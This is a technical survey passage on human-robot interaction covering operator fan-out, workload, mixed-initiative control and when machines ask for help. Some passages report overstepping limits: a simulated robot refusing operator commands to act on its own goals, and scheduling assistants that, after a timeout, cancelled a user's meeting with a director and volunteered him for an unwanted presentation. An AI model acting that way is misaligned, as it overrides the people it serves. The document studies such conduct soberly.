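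The 70 per cent limit is best treated as a warning level, because waits grow as utilisation rises and do not jump at that point. Cummings and Mitchell call utilisation a gross measure because it does not distinguish between kinds of interaction. An operator who is busy 60 per cent of the time with difficult decisions may be worse off than one busy 75 per cent of the time with easy ones.

### The trade-off between autonomy, performance and workload

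More autonomy usually lengthens the neglect time and so reduces the operator's load, but the robot may perform worse than it would under closer control. Nielsen, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Experiments in Human-Robot Teams*, measured this trade-off with one person and three robots mapping an indoor space. The person could drive a robot with a joystick, tell it which way to turn at the next junction, or mark a region on the map and let it explore there alone. The researchers tested seven combinations of these three methods.

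| Control of the three robots | Time to finish the map | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Two by turns, one by joystick | 525 s | 0.63 |
| Three by turns | 569 s | 0.23 |
| One by region, one by turns, one by joystick | 610 s | 0.62 |
| One by region, two by turns | 675 s | 0.20 |
| Two by region, one by turns | 773 s | 0.09 |
| Two by region, one by joystick | 775 s | 0.59 |
| Three by region | 984 s | 0.06 |

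The team with the most autonomy took nearly twice as long as the fastest one, but the operator's workload score was about a tenth as high. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, report that, in general, reducing the robots' autonomy could improve performance but also increase workload.

The time lost by reducing the operator's workload varied greatly. Replacing the joystick in the fastest team with turn instructions added only 44 seconds and cut the workload score by almost two-thirds. When the other two robots explored regions by themselves, driving the third by joystick saved no time compared with turn instructions, but the workload score was more than six times as high. A designer who compared only the two extremes would miss these combinations, which reduce workload with little or no delay.

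The workload score came from joystick movements, mouse speed, clicks and switches between robots. It therefore measured how active the operators were, so someone who watched anxiously without touching the controls would have scored almost nothing. The sample was also small. One of the paper's captions lists four participants, while the later summary lists ten.

A trial in the 2003 paper by Crandall and colleagues gave the opposite result for performance. One person guided three simulated robots to a series of goals, and teams generally finished sooner when they had more region-controlled robots, which planned their own routes and didn't need directing at every junction. The researchers also found that a robot performed best with a certain amount of the operator's attention and worse with more.

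The 2005 study by Crandall and colleagues suggests why such results differ. In a simulation with 40 participants, robots that followed a series of points on a map did better overall than robots that took instructions one junction at a time. After 30 seconds of neglect, the map-following robots still worked at about 40 per cent of their capacity, while the others had stopped or nearly stopped. The researchers then had eight people control a real robot in a condemned building, with Tetris as the other task. Map-following again needed less attention, but junction-by-junction control performed better.

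Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the real robot's imprecise estimate of its own position, which misplaced the points on the map. The drawback of autonomy in that building came from a technical fault, and a robot with better positioning might not have had it. The trade-off therefore has to be measured for each robot and task, and again after a major upgrade.

The operator's load also depends on how well each robot must perform. A higher standard shortens a robot's neglect time, even if the robot is unchanged, because the operator must return to it sooner. A fan-out figure therefore means little unless the designer also states the performance threshold used to calculate it.

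### Where the estimates go wrong

Neglect times measured on unattended robots tend to be too long. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first placed a simulated robot at random in a maze, gave it a random goal and timed how long it kept making progress. Real users left the robots alone for much less time. They saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robot to solve small problems. Olsen and Wood got better results when they timed each robot from one command until it stopped or received another. An operator's distrust can thus reduce fan-out as much as a fault in the robot can, and the designer should measure neglect time with operators at the controls.

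Olsen and Wood then had groups of eight people race each other for prizes, each with 18 robots in a maze. On average, users kept 1.5 of the simplest robots moving at once, 2.9 of those that could bounce off obstacles and 5.1 of those that could plan a path. With fewer obstacles, the average for the path-planning robots rose to 9.1. Because the screen and controls were identical, interaction time should have been the same for all three types, and the calculated values did not differ significantly.

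This supports the formula less strongly than it may seem to, because Olsen and Wood did not measure the time spent on each robot directly. They calculated interaction time by dividing the average time that a robot stayed active by the average number of active robots, which is arithmetically close to the average time between commands. The experiment showed that users gave commands at much the same pace whichever type of robot they had.

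Interaction time also changes with the number of robots, although the formula treats it as fixed. When operators return to a robot, they must remember or work out where it is and what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich think this is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Consistent with this, when Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots down, users kept an average of 4.4 going instead of 1.6, and the calculated interaction time rose by almost 40 per cent.

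If regaining awareness adds 5 seconds to each interaction at the plant, an operator with five robots is busy 76 per cent of the time instead of 64 when no approval is required, and the average wait rises from 12 seconds to 22. Some researchers therefore measure the time it takes to regain awareness separately. Scholtz did this for different kinds of intervention in semi-autonomous vehicles in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*.

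The queue calculation leaves out problems the operator fails to notice, because it has a free operator turn immediately to the next robot that needs help. In the drone experiment, unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting. The plant's 12 seconds is realistic only if each robot reliably alerts the operator when it needs help.

Linked tasks can make the estimates wrong in either direction. In the three-robot trial, which Crandall and colleagues also report in their 2005 paper, any robot could collect any goal. The researchers predicted the teams' times from measurements of single robots. In complex mazes, teams that needed a lot of guidance finished much sooner than predicted. Their operators had stationed the robots in different areas and ignored any robot with no goal nearby. The researchers still predicted the order of the teams almost correctly, so the method may be more reliable for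 comparing designs than for predicting exact times. Links can also cause delays, for example when two inspection robots need the same lift and one blocks it by stopping inside to wait for approval. The assumption of independence fits even less well when robots share out work among themselves.

Operators also differ. Nielsen and colleagues found the most variation in the trials with a joystick, where less experienced users sometimes became overwhelmed. Some of Olsen and Wood's first participants, who were paid regardless of performance, made little effort, and fan-out was higher once there were prizes. Volunteers competing for money in short sessions probably achieve more than an employee can sustain through a night shift. A designer could repeat the calculation with the interaction times of the slowest operators who will do the job, as well as the average.

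*Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012) found similarly mixed results across 53 works on uncrewed vehicles. Giving an operator more vehicles generally raised workload and lowered situation awareness, but its effect on performance was inconsistent. A team can get more done with an extra robot even if each robot waits longer. Without the approval, for example, going from five robots to seven at the plant raises the average number at work from 3.8 to 4.9.

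*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* describes a more recent experiment on the load of monitoring, which fan-out omits. In it, 24 people each monitored between three and nine simulated automated vehicles in a suburban setting, without interacting with them directly. Earlier estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise ranged from two to 12, and the researchers attribute much of this spread to studies that mixed monitoring with direct interaction. Coventry University, where the work took place, reported in 2025 that five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming the operator.

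The figure of five therefore applies only to watching, and an operator who must also answer requests may manage fewer vehicles. The result shows a gap in the fan-out formula, although it does not test the formula directly. Under the formula, vehicles that never need help have unlimited neglect time, so one person could supervise any number of them. But if someone still has to watch those vehicles for trouble, the watching takes attention even when none of them needs help, and the designer has to include it in the operator's load.

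## Choosing who may change the level of autonomy

Deciding when to change a machine's level of autonomy also takes attention, and fan-out doesn't account for this either. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) had 23 people drive a simulated robot through a maze and back. Their mean NASA-TLX workload score was 47.8 with only a joystick, 35.2 when they could only click destinations on a map, and 41.4 when they could switch between the two by pressing a button.

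People drove best with the button, which let them switch between the joystick and the map. Their runs took 413.6 seconds on average, compared with 429.6 by joystick alone and 483.9 by map alone, and collisions were as rare as with the map alone. But people found the button harder work than the map, and some called it more stressful, though also more fun. Chiou and colleagues suggest that judging when to switch adds to the workload. The button may also have been harder work because people using it spent part of each run on the joystick, the most tiring of the three methods.

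If deciding when to change the level of autonomy burdens the operator, a designer can give some or all of that decision to the machine, so that the robot no longer depends on a busy operator to switch levels. Under machine initiative, however, only the software can change the level. It may take or return control at a bad moment, and the operator cannot reverse the change. Under mixed initiative, both can change the level, so the operator can step in, but each can also undo the other's changes.

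### A switcher that compares the robot with an ideal

For mixed initiative, the software needs a way to detect when the level of autonomy should change. Some designers have proposed using signs of stress or drowsiness in the operator. Chiou and colleagues used only the robot's progress towards its destination.

The operator first sets a destination on a map of the building. A planner finds the shortest feasible path and continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving along it. The planner works from the map alone and ignores any obstacle that the map does not show, so its answer is an upper limit on what the robot could achieve. The software then compares this ideal with the robot's actual speed:

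error = ideal speed − actual speed

The robot cannot change its speed by more than 0.1 metres per second in one step, so the error is at most 0.1. The error reaches that maximum when the robot stands still when it should be moving.

The raw error jumps about, for example when the robot slows for a corner. The software therefore smooths it, giving each new reading a weight of 0.06:

smoothed error = 0.06 × new error + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

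A single reading of 0.1 raises the smoothed error from zero to only 0.006. If the robot stays still, the smoothed error reaches 0.046 after ten readings and passes 0.07 at the twentieth.

The first version of the switcher used 0.07 metres per second as a plain threshold. Above it, control switched between the operator and the robot's navigation. Chiou and colleagues found the weight and the threshold by replaying the recorded runs of people who had used the button. They tried many pairs of values and kept the pair whose switches came closest in time to the operators' own, with a penalty for each switch that no operator had made.

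In a small pilot trial, this version switched far too often and got in the operators' way. The recordings may be one reason, because people do not switch only when performance drops. *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation* (Chiou, 2017) describes an operator who switched 37 times in a run, briefly taking the joystick wherever he felt the robot was driving badly, such as at sharp corners. Software fitted to such recordings may copy operators' habits as well as their good judgement.

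The second version used fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to several categories. A smoothed error of 0.07, for instance, counts as two-thirds "medium" and one-quarter "large". The software also takes account of whether the robot is reversing. It applies three rules:

- If the error is small or medium, leave control where it is.
- If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, switch.
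- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, leave control where it is.

The third rule exists because a reversing robot is probably backing out of a tight spot, and a change of driver halfway could cause a collision.

The fuzzy categories probably had less effect than the rule about reversing. Under their published definitions, "large" outweighs "medium" once the smoothed error reaches about 0.074. For a robot that has stopped completely, this happens at the 22nd reading, only two readings after it would have crossed the old threshold.

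### The simulation and the effect of practice

Chiou and colleagues first tested the fuzzy switcher in the simulated maze from 2016. In one part of the maze, artificial sensor noise disrupted the robot's navigation. In another, operators had to compare ten pairs of three-dimensional shapes and were told to prioritize this over driving. Sixteen of the earlier participants returned, and each made one run under mixed initiative and one under machine-initiative, in which they had no button. An alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen announced each switch the software made. The researchers took the human-initiative results from the same people's runs in the first experiment.

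| Average per run | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative | Machine-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| NASA-TLX score | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Time to compare the shapes | 40.0 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
| Changes of level | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

On these figures, human-initiative was the slowest and most tiring arrangement. However, the human-initiative runs took place seven months before the others, so everyone had more practice by the time they used the switcher. That practice could have made them faster and less strained regardless of what the software did.

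The software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run, and it started none for four of the 16 people. Operators still pressed the button about 12 times per run, slightly more than under human initiative, so the lower workload under mixed initiative did not come from pressing it less. Those who had switched often in the first experiment did so again, which suggests they kept their old habits.

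It may have come from reassurance, since most participants said in informal conversations that they trusted the software to take over if they neglected the robot. They compared the shapes about as quickly as they did with no robot to run, when the task took them 34 seconds. But this was also their second time doing the shape task, so practice could explain their speed too.

The comparison between mixed-initiative and machine-initiative control is more reliable, because each participant in the second experiment used both and the researchers varied the order. Having the button to switch levels of autonomy saved 18 seconds per run, but workload scores were about four points higher with it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The participants had already practised switching in that maze, so novices might gain less from the button.

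In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019) measured the effect of practice. Ten people used human-initiative and ten used mixed initiative, and everyone drove the same simulated rescue course five times. Between the first run and the fifth, the average time fell from 290.8 to 280.1 seconds under human-initiative and from 291.5 to 281.6 under mixed initiative. The two groups did not differ significantly in time on either run, or in workload, which averaged 31.0 under human-initiative and 37.5 under mixed initiative.

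Chiou and colleagues conclude that learning explains part of mixed initiative's earlier advantage, but it may not explain all of it. Four further runs saved people about 10 seconds, or less than 4 per cent, while the gap between human initiative and mixed initiative in the maze was 44 seconds, or nearly 11 per cent. This comparison is rough because the courses and the training differed. With ten people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference, so it does not prove that the two arrangements are equally good.

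Participants were still improving after about an hour and a quarter. An experienced operator finished in 273 seconds under human-initiative control and 272 under mixed-initiative control, much faster than the participants' fifth runs. In that operator's mixed-initiative run, the software never initiated a change in the level of autonomy. A skilled operator controlling only one robot may leave the software little to correct.

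### Conflict for control

The simulated maze suited the switcher because it had only one route and the robot had no reason to leave it. Chiou and colleagues then tried a physical robot in a university building. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, drove it from another room. They visited three points in a set order, looking for stuffed animals that stood for victims and signs that marked hazards. After each visit they had to sketch what they had found on a floor plan. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces confused the laser sensor, and the wireless signal was weak in one office. This time everyone used all the arrangements in the same experiment, in varying order.

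| Average per run | Joystick only | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| NASA-TLX score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Changes of level | – | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Human-initiative was clearly faster than the joystick alone. Mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either in time. Its workload score also did not differ significantly from that of human-initiative, although a test with so few people could easily miss a difference. Mixed initiative no longer had an advantage, and the averages now favored human-initiative.

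The researchers put this down mainly to a conflict for control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it or to see it in better light. Others struggled through the narrow doorway. The switcher measured only progress towards the set destination, so it registered a large error and turned on the robot's own navigation. Operators who had not finished then took the joystick back. Several said they generally trusted the software but felt it stopped them from driving freely.

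The switch counts fit this account. In an average run, the software made 3.4 of the 15.1 switches and operators made about 11.7, compared with 9.1 under human-initiative. Operators may have made the extra 2.6 switches to reverse most of the software's decisions, though the totals do not show which switch followed which. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer. Either the conflict slowed operators down, or the software stepped in more often for those who were already slow.

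After every switch, the software waited a couple of seconds before it could start another, but this did not solve the problem because reading a sign or squeezing past a box takes longer. Chiou and colleagues propose that the software should predict what the operator is trying to do, explain its switches, and negotiate a handover that the operator can refuse. A simpler measure would be a "hold" button for operators who are about to leave the route on purpose, though it would add an action that they would have to remember.

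Bruemmer, Few and colleagues had met the same problem years earlier. Their 2005 paper, *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control*, describes a robot that automatically began a manoeuvre to free itself when it got stuck. Video from an early trial showed that this confused some operators and led to a fight for control, so the designers made the robot ask permission first. That ended the surprise, but a stuck robot then had to wait for an answer.

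Operators may also resist a machine because they cannot tell why it has acted. In Bruemmer and colleagues' trials, the robot stopped automatically to avoid collisions. As it approached a doorway, the door frame left the camera's view long before the robot was through. Operators saw the next room on the screen and kept pushing the joystick, but the robot did not move. The researchers therefore tried replacing the video with a three-dimensional map that the robot built as it went.

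In a test of the map, 64 visitors to a science centre each had three minutes to explore a maze. People with the map explored as much as those with video, but moved the joystick less and pushed towards a blocked direction an average of 11.0 times, compared with 14.3. The robot had the same authority to stop in both cases, so a better view of its surroundings was enough to make operators work against it less often.

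### How much the machine does and who may change it

Bruemmer and colleagues' other two experiments compared a "safe" mode, in which the person drove and the robot only prevented collisions, with a "shared" mode, in which the robot drove but yielded for a while whenever the person moved the joystick. The robot normally allows operators to change modes, but each participant had one mode throughout. The results are therefore not evidence in favour of mixed initiative, even though the researchers use that term for their whole system.

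In the first experiment, 107 visitors to an exhibition, with an average age of 14, had 60 seconds each to find five objects. They found an average of 2.87 in shared mode and 2.35 in safe mode. In the last experiment, 20 teams of six divided up the camera, the driving and the map reading, and searched for three mannequins. Teams in shared mode took 467 seconds on average, compared with 641 in safe mode, and pushed towards an obstacle 17 times, compared with 25. Dividing the work among six people kept each person's load low, so the robot's driving seems to help even when nobody is overloaded.

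These results support letting a robot do more of the driving, at least when the operators are novices, but they do not show who should decide when the robot drives. A designer could accept them and still let only the operator change modes.

Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, went further and let a robot refuse commands. Ten students each took part in a pretend space mission. They solved multiplication problems that stood for measurements of rocks and, at the same time, directed a simulated robot by voice to a place with a good radio signal. The robot had to send the results from there before four minutes were up. In half of the runs it did only what the student said. In the other half it could also act on its own goals, which it ranked by this formula:

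priority = (benefit − cost) × urgency

Obeying commands had a benefit of 1,800, a cost of 600 and a constant urgency of 0.5, which gives a priority of 600. Sending the data had the same benefit and a cost of 200, but its urgency rose steadily from 0 to 0.46 over the four minutes. At 150 seconds, the robot began looking for a good signal by itself. The priority of sending the data passed 600 after about 196 seconds, and the robot started the transmission without waiting for an order. If a command interfered, the robot declined it and gave the reason.

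| Average per student | Robot only obeys | Robot may act on its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions in three runs | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Commands given | 79.9 | 54.4 |
| Problems completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Problems solved correctly | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The students gave about a third fewer commands and succeeded far more often. They did no more of the arithmetic, and their improvement in accuracy could be due to chance. Schermerhorn and Scheutz take the results as evidence of lower mental load, but they did not measure it directly. A robot that searches for a signal on its own needs fewer commands, whether or not the person feels less busy.

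Nine of the ten students gave at least one command that the robot refused. Even so, they rated it no more disobedient than the robot that always complied, and more like a member of the team. The switcher in the university building, by contrast, caused irritation. This may be because the space robot pursued a goal that the student shared and gave its reasons, while the switcher headed for a destination that the operator had temporarily abandoned, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

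The space robot's initiative was also designed to help the mission. Schermerhorn and Scheutz left robots whose own decisions harm the mission for later study, and they suspected that people might be less tolerant of a disobedient robot in the same room. Their experiment therefore shows only that people can accept a robot's refusal when it turns out well. An operator at the chemical plant would also need protection against refusals that turn out badly.

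### One supervisor and 200 searchers

An operator can usually notice when a single robot's level of autonomy should change, but nobody can follow 200 robots at once, so the argument for letting the machines initiate some changes is stronger for large groups. In Hardin and Goodrich's simulated wilderness search, the supervisor had ten minutes to find five missing people. Each person had left ten belongings nearby as clues, which the supervisor had to distinguish from hundreds of irrelevant objects.

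The researchers tested two other versions besides the supervisor-only one. Under machine initiative, the supervisor only accepted or rejected objects. When an accepted object belonged to a missing person, some searchers automatically began a close search around it. Under mixed initiative, the searchers did the same, but the supervisor could also choose areas to send them to. A searcher that finished its area picked another instead of waiting.

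In the first experiment, the three arrangements did equally well at finding missing people. For the second, which had 18 participants, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the searchers and halved their chance of noticing an object. This made a coarse sweep of the whole area less likely to succeed, so where the supervisor sent the searchers mattered more.

| Second experiment | Human-initiative | Machine-initiative | Mixed-initiative |
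|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people found | Most (joint) | Fewest | Most (joint) |
| Ground covered | Under 55% | Almost 90% | 63% |
| Time searchers stood idle | 18% | None | None |
| Average wait for a decision on an object | 923 steps | 163 steps | 550 steps |

Machine initiative covered the most ground and gave the supervisor the least work, but it found the fewest people. Under machine initiative the searchers spread out evenly, while supervisors concentrated them where they were likely to find someone. Mixed initiative found as many people as human initiative and cut the wait for a decision by 40 per cent. It also scored highest on a second measure of success, which combined how likely a person was to be in an area with how thoroughly the searchers had covered it.

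This is the best evidence for mixed initiative among these experiments, but its advantage over machine-initiative in finding people appeared only after the researchers made the searchers weaker. They acknowledge that the new settings no longer matched the models they had taken from search and rescue experts. With the earlier, more capable searchers, the choice of arrangement made no measurable difference to the main task.

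Supervisors also misused their authority at times. They overrode searchers that were already doing useful work, and often sent distant ones when others were closer. Hardin and Goodrich think the team could tolerate this inefficiency because so many other searchers were at work. A supervisor with five robots has less room for such mistakes.

From these results and earlier failures of mixed initiative, they draw two conditions for it to work with large teams. In most circumstances, the machines must be able to make progress without waiting for a person. The screen must also let the operator quickly understand and change what several machines are doing and about to do. They also conclude that people and machines must have complementary abilities. The supervisor's right to redirect the searchers would have helped little if the supervisor had known no better than they did where to look.

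The inspection robots at the chemical plant meet the first condition in mapped corridors, where each can keep working while the operator deals with another. They don't meet it at the door of an unmapped room if the rules allow them only to wait for permission to enter. Allowing a robot to photograph the next gauge on its list while it waits would help it meet the condition, and it would still need permission to enter the room.

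### A rule of choice

A reasonable rule is to let either the operator or the machine change the level of autonomy, depending on which can reliably detect the need for a change first. The other should be able to refuse or reverse the change when there is time.

Human-initiative usually suits one robot with an attentive operator. It is simple to build, and it clearly outperformed the joystick in the university building, where adding the switcher brought no measurable benefit. Machine-initiative suits changes that no operator could make in time, such as a stop before a collision. It may also suit work in which the operator has little useful knowledge to add. Its low workload scores in the maze are not a sufficient reason to choose it, since a supervisor can have less to do while the team finds fewer people, as happened in the wilderness search.

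Mixed initiative is worth its extra complexity when the operator is often busy elsewhere or has many machines that can work alone. It also offers protection if the radio link fails or the operator falls ill. Chiou and colleagues consider this an important advantage, but their experiments did not test it.

The operator and the software can have unequal rights to change the level of autonomy. At the plant, the software might switch a robot from the joystick to its own navigation only if the robot has stood still for 30 seconds, the operator has not touched the controls and nobody has pressed "hold". The operator could take control back at any time. This would deal with a neglected robot and avoid most of the conflicts seen in the university building, where people were actively driving when the software intervened. The 30 seconds is a guess that the plant would have to adjust after trials.

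A poor choice leaves traces in the logs, if they record who started each change and when.

| Pattern in the logs | Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reverses the software's switches within seconds | The software is working towards the wrong goal | Add a "hold" button, or make the destination easy to change |
| Robots stand idle while the operator is busy with others | Only the operator may change the level | Let robots continue alone where a mistake is easy to undo |
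| The operator takes over again and again at the same place | Weak navigation there, or habit | Watch some of these runs, then improve the navigation or the training |
| The software hardly ever starts a switch | The operator already switches in time, or the software misses problems | Check the runs in which a robot stood still for long |
| The operator steers against a robot that has stopped itself | The screen does not show the reason | Display the obstacle and the robot's position |

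None of these patterns is proof by itself. An operator who reverses a switch may be wrong, for example when a supervisor pulls a searcher away from a promising area. The plant should therefore check what happened after the reversal. If robots generally get stuck or lose time after the operator takes control back, the software's switch was probably correct, and removing its permission to switch would make matters worse.

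## Deciding when a machine should ask for help and what it does without an answer

A machine that can ask its operator for help needs a rule for when to do so. Asking too early takes up the operator's time with a problem the machine could have solved alone, while asking too late means the machine has already wasted time on attempts that were likely to fail. The machine also needs a fallback for when nobody answers, since the operator may be busy with another machine or may not have noticed the request.

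### Comparing the robot's next attempt with the operator's

A simple rule would be to try twice and then ask. Sellner, Heger and colleagues, in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, argue that no fixed rule of this kind suits every case. Their three robots assembled a square frame from beams and connectors, as a small-scale version of building solar power arrays in orbit. At the start of each task, and again after each failure, the software estimated how long the task would take if the robot made the next attempt and how long if the operator did. Whoever had the shorter expected time made the attempt. The robot's estimate is:

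expected time = p × time to succeed + (1 − p) × (time to fail + expected time afterwards)

Here p is the robot's chance of success. The expected time after a failure is again the shorter of the two estimates, recalculated with that failure added to the robot's record. The same formula gives the operator's estimate, using the operator's own record.

The figures come from logs of earlier attempts. The software groups these attempts by how many times the robot had already failed at the task, because Sellner and colleagues found that one failure was a good predictor of another. It averages the times for successes and failures separately, because failures often took much longer. It keeps a separate record for each operator, so a robot may ask a skilled operator for help at once but try by itself when a slower one is on duty.

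Suppose a robot at the chemical plant has to work its camera into position to read an awkwardly placed gauge. Its first attempt succeeds 75 per cent of the time and takes 60 seconds, but a failed attempt takes 100. The operator always succeeds, in 120 seconds. If the robot tries first and asks for help only after a failure, the expected time is:

0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × (100 + 120) = 100 seconds

This is 20 seconds less than asking at once, so the robot tries. If it fails, its chance of success on the next attempt drops to 40 per cent, and the expected time with a retry is:

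0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × (100 + 120) = 156 seconds

Asking would take only 120 seconds, so the robot now asks.

Compared with asking at once, an attempt saves 60 seconds if it works and wastes 100 if it fails. The robot should therefore try only if its chance of success is above 62.5 per cent. A short record may not be enough to tell whether it is. A robot that has succeeded in 18 of 24 attempts, or 75 per cent, could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 55 to 88 per cent.

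An operator's average past time is also a poor predictor while they are still learning, because their next attempt will probably be faster. Sellner and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to each novice's times. A logarithmic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, predicted the time of the next attempt better than a straight line, an exponential curve or a quadratic one. Operators' times had generally levelled off after 15 to 20 attempts at a task, and the software then went back to using averages.

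### When the operator is already busy

The published rule leaves out the operator's other work. Several robots may ask the same operator for help at once, each using an estimate that treats the operator as available. Sellner and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause significant delays and propose adding the expected wait to the operator's time.

Suppose every request in the gauge example waits q seconds in a queue. After one failure, asking at once takes 120 + q seconds. Retrying takes 156 + 0.6q seconds on average, because the robot joins the queue only if the retry fails. The two times are equal when q is 90, so the robot should retry if the wait is longer than 90 seconds.

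The average wait in the earlier queue calculation for the plant was far shorter, at 12 seconds with five robots and no route approvals, but each interaction took only 15 seconds. If the operator needs two minutes to position a camera for one robot, another that calls just afterward can wait more than 90 seconds. A robot can also wait that long if the operator doesn't notice its request, like the unnoticed problems in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

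The rule also compares only completion times and ignores how much of the operator's time the task takes. Without a queue, a retry after the first failure adds an average of 36 seconds to the task. But it cuts the operator's expected work from 120 seconds to 72, because the robot succeeds alone 40 per cent of the time. The retry is worthwhile if a second of the operator's time is worth more than three-quarters of a second of the robot's. Sellner and colleagues considered a fuller cost model that included labour, hardware and repairs, but left it for future work.

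Operators also had no effective way to refuse a task. If they handed it back, the software repeated its calculation and very likely reached the same result, so it returned the task to them. Sellner and colleagues suggest letting the operator force the robot to make the next attempt. At the plant, this could be a "not now" button.

Late handovers also distort the records. When the robot or the operator gives up near the end of a task, the other can finish it quickly, and the software counts this as a fast success. The robot might then ask for help too often because the operator's record includes several tasks that the robot had almost finished.

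The software can also ask the operator to hand a task back. It counts an attempt by either the robot or the operator as a failure once the attempt has run well past the average time. Sellner and colleagues relied on this limit because operators rarely, if ever, gave up control voluntarily.

### Asking for part of a task

A machine can ask for help with only part of a task. Sellner and colleagues split most tasks into an action part and a monitoring part, and the operator could take over either one. For example, the robot was good at sliding a beam into a connector but couldn't always detect when the beam was in place, because the final gap was about as small as the error in the camera's measurements. The operator could judge this from the video while the robot kept control of its arm.

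The reverse division suited the search for a lost marker, a barcode that the camera robot used to locate objects. A person could point the camera to where the marker was likely to be, whereas the robot by itself scanned the area in a blind grid pattern. The software still did the monitoring, because people could not easily tell when it had detected a marker.

A narrow request probably takes less of the operator's time than a full takeover, although Sellner and colleagues did not measure the difference. At the plant, the robot could position its camera by itself and ask the operator only whether the gauge is legible.

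### The assembly experiment

Sellner and colleagues compared four ways of building one side of the frame. One robot carried the cameras, a crane held the connectors still, and a third robot inserted the beams. In the first arrangement, the robots worked alone, and in the second, an operator controlled everything remotely. In the third, a machine-initiative arrangement, the operator helped only when the software requested it. In the fourth, a mixed-initiative arrangement, the operator could also step in at any time.

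During the machine-initiative trials, the operator worked on another task with the robots' screen and video turned off, and heard a sound when the robots needed help. During the mixed-initiative trials, the operator watched the robots constantly and had instructions to take over whenever a person could do part of the work faster.

The two operators were members of the project. The researchers had hoped to use outsiders, but novices were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training. Each operator completed 12 trials by remote control, 16 under machine initiative and 20 under mixed initiative. The robots ran another 24 trials alone, for a total of 120.

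The robots succeeded in 75 per cent of trials when working alone and in 96 per cent when operators controlled them remotely. Average times ranged from 437 to 492 seconds for the arrangements with some autonomy and from 729 to 911 seconds for remote control. The NASA-TLX workload scores with help on request or mixed initiative were about half those for remote control.

The success rate generally rose with the operator's involvement, but for one operator it was no higher under machine initiative than when the robots worked alone. Sellner and colleagues point out that robots can ask for help only with failures they detect. If a robot wrongly registers its task as finished, even the best rule for when to ask will not help.

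When helping only on request, one operator reported a low workload, while the other found the arrangement frustrating, probably because of constant requests. Under this rule, operators with better records get more requests, so a strong operator may barely return to the other task before the next one. Sellner and colleagues therefore often prefer mixed initiative for strong operators, who can then manage their own workload better. They prefer machine initiative when a few people must look after many teams, provided that the robots detect their errors reliably.

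The average times and workload scores exclude failed trials, which makes the robots look better than they were. They failed six of 24 trials when working alone, compared with one of 24 under remote control. If the robots had to repeat each failed side, and a failure took as long as a success, they would need about 584 seconds per completed side instead of 438. If failures took twice as long, they would need about 730 seconds, roughly the same as the faster operator took by remote control. A failure in orbit might also damage parts that nobody can replace.

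The experiment supports letting robots ask for help, but it doesn't show that a rule this elaborate is necessary. None of the trials used a simpler rule, such as asking after two failures, which might have worked just as well.

### Assistants that acted after five minutes

The problem is harder when the operator does not answer at all, especially if other people are waiting for the decision. A research group at the University of Southern California encountered this in 2000, when its members began using software assistants in their daily work. Each assistant acted for one person and could postpone meetings when its user was late, volunteer the user for a presentation and order lunch.

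*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the assistants first learned when to ask. In each situation, an assistant recorded roughly a dozen facts and the action its user preferred. From these it built a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to an action. It also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future, and used the replies to build a second tree for deciding when to ask.

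Early tests went well, but an assistant that had learned to ask would then wait indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues sat in the meeting room while it waited for a user who could not be reached. The developers added a limit of five minutes, after which the assistant acted alone. Performance improved, but once the assistants were running around the clock, there were some serious failures:

- One assistant generalised too far from its training examples and cancelled its user's meeting with the division director.
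- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- An assistant postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- The assistant that had cancelled the meeting with the director also volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give, after the time limit had passed.

The five-minute limit did not depend on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Cancelling a meeting by mistake is much worse than postponing it for 15 minutes, and postponing it would have given the user more time to reply. The assistant that moved a meeting almost 50 times had the opposite problem. Each delay was reasonable by itself, but the assistant never evaluated a single longer one.

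### Planning what follows a request

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of steps that each either pass the decision to someone or change the arrangements with other people. For example, an assistant might ask its user and wait five minutes, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again and then decide alone. The sequence ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision.

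To compare sequences, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each:

expected utility = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has control then, and W(t) is the total cost of having waited until t. The integral covers every time at which the decision could come. For a machine that asks and then acts alone at time T, the formula becomes:

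expected utility = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> P(t) × [Q<sub>human</sub> − W(t)] dt + (chance of no reply by T) × [Q<sub>machine</sub> − W(T)]

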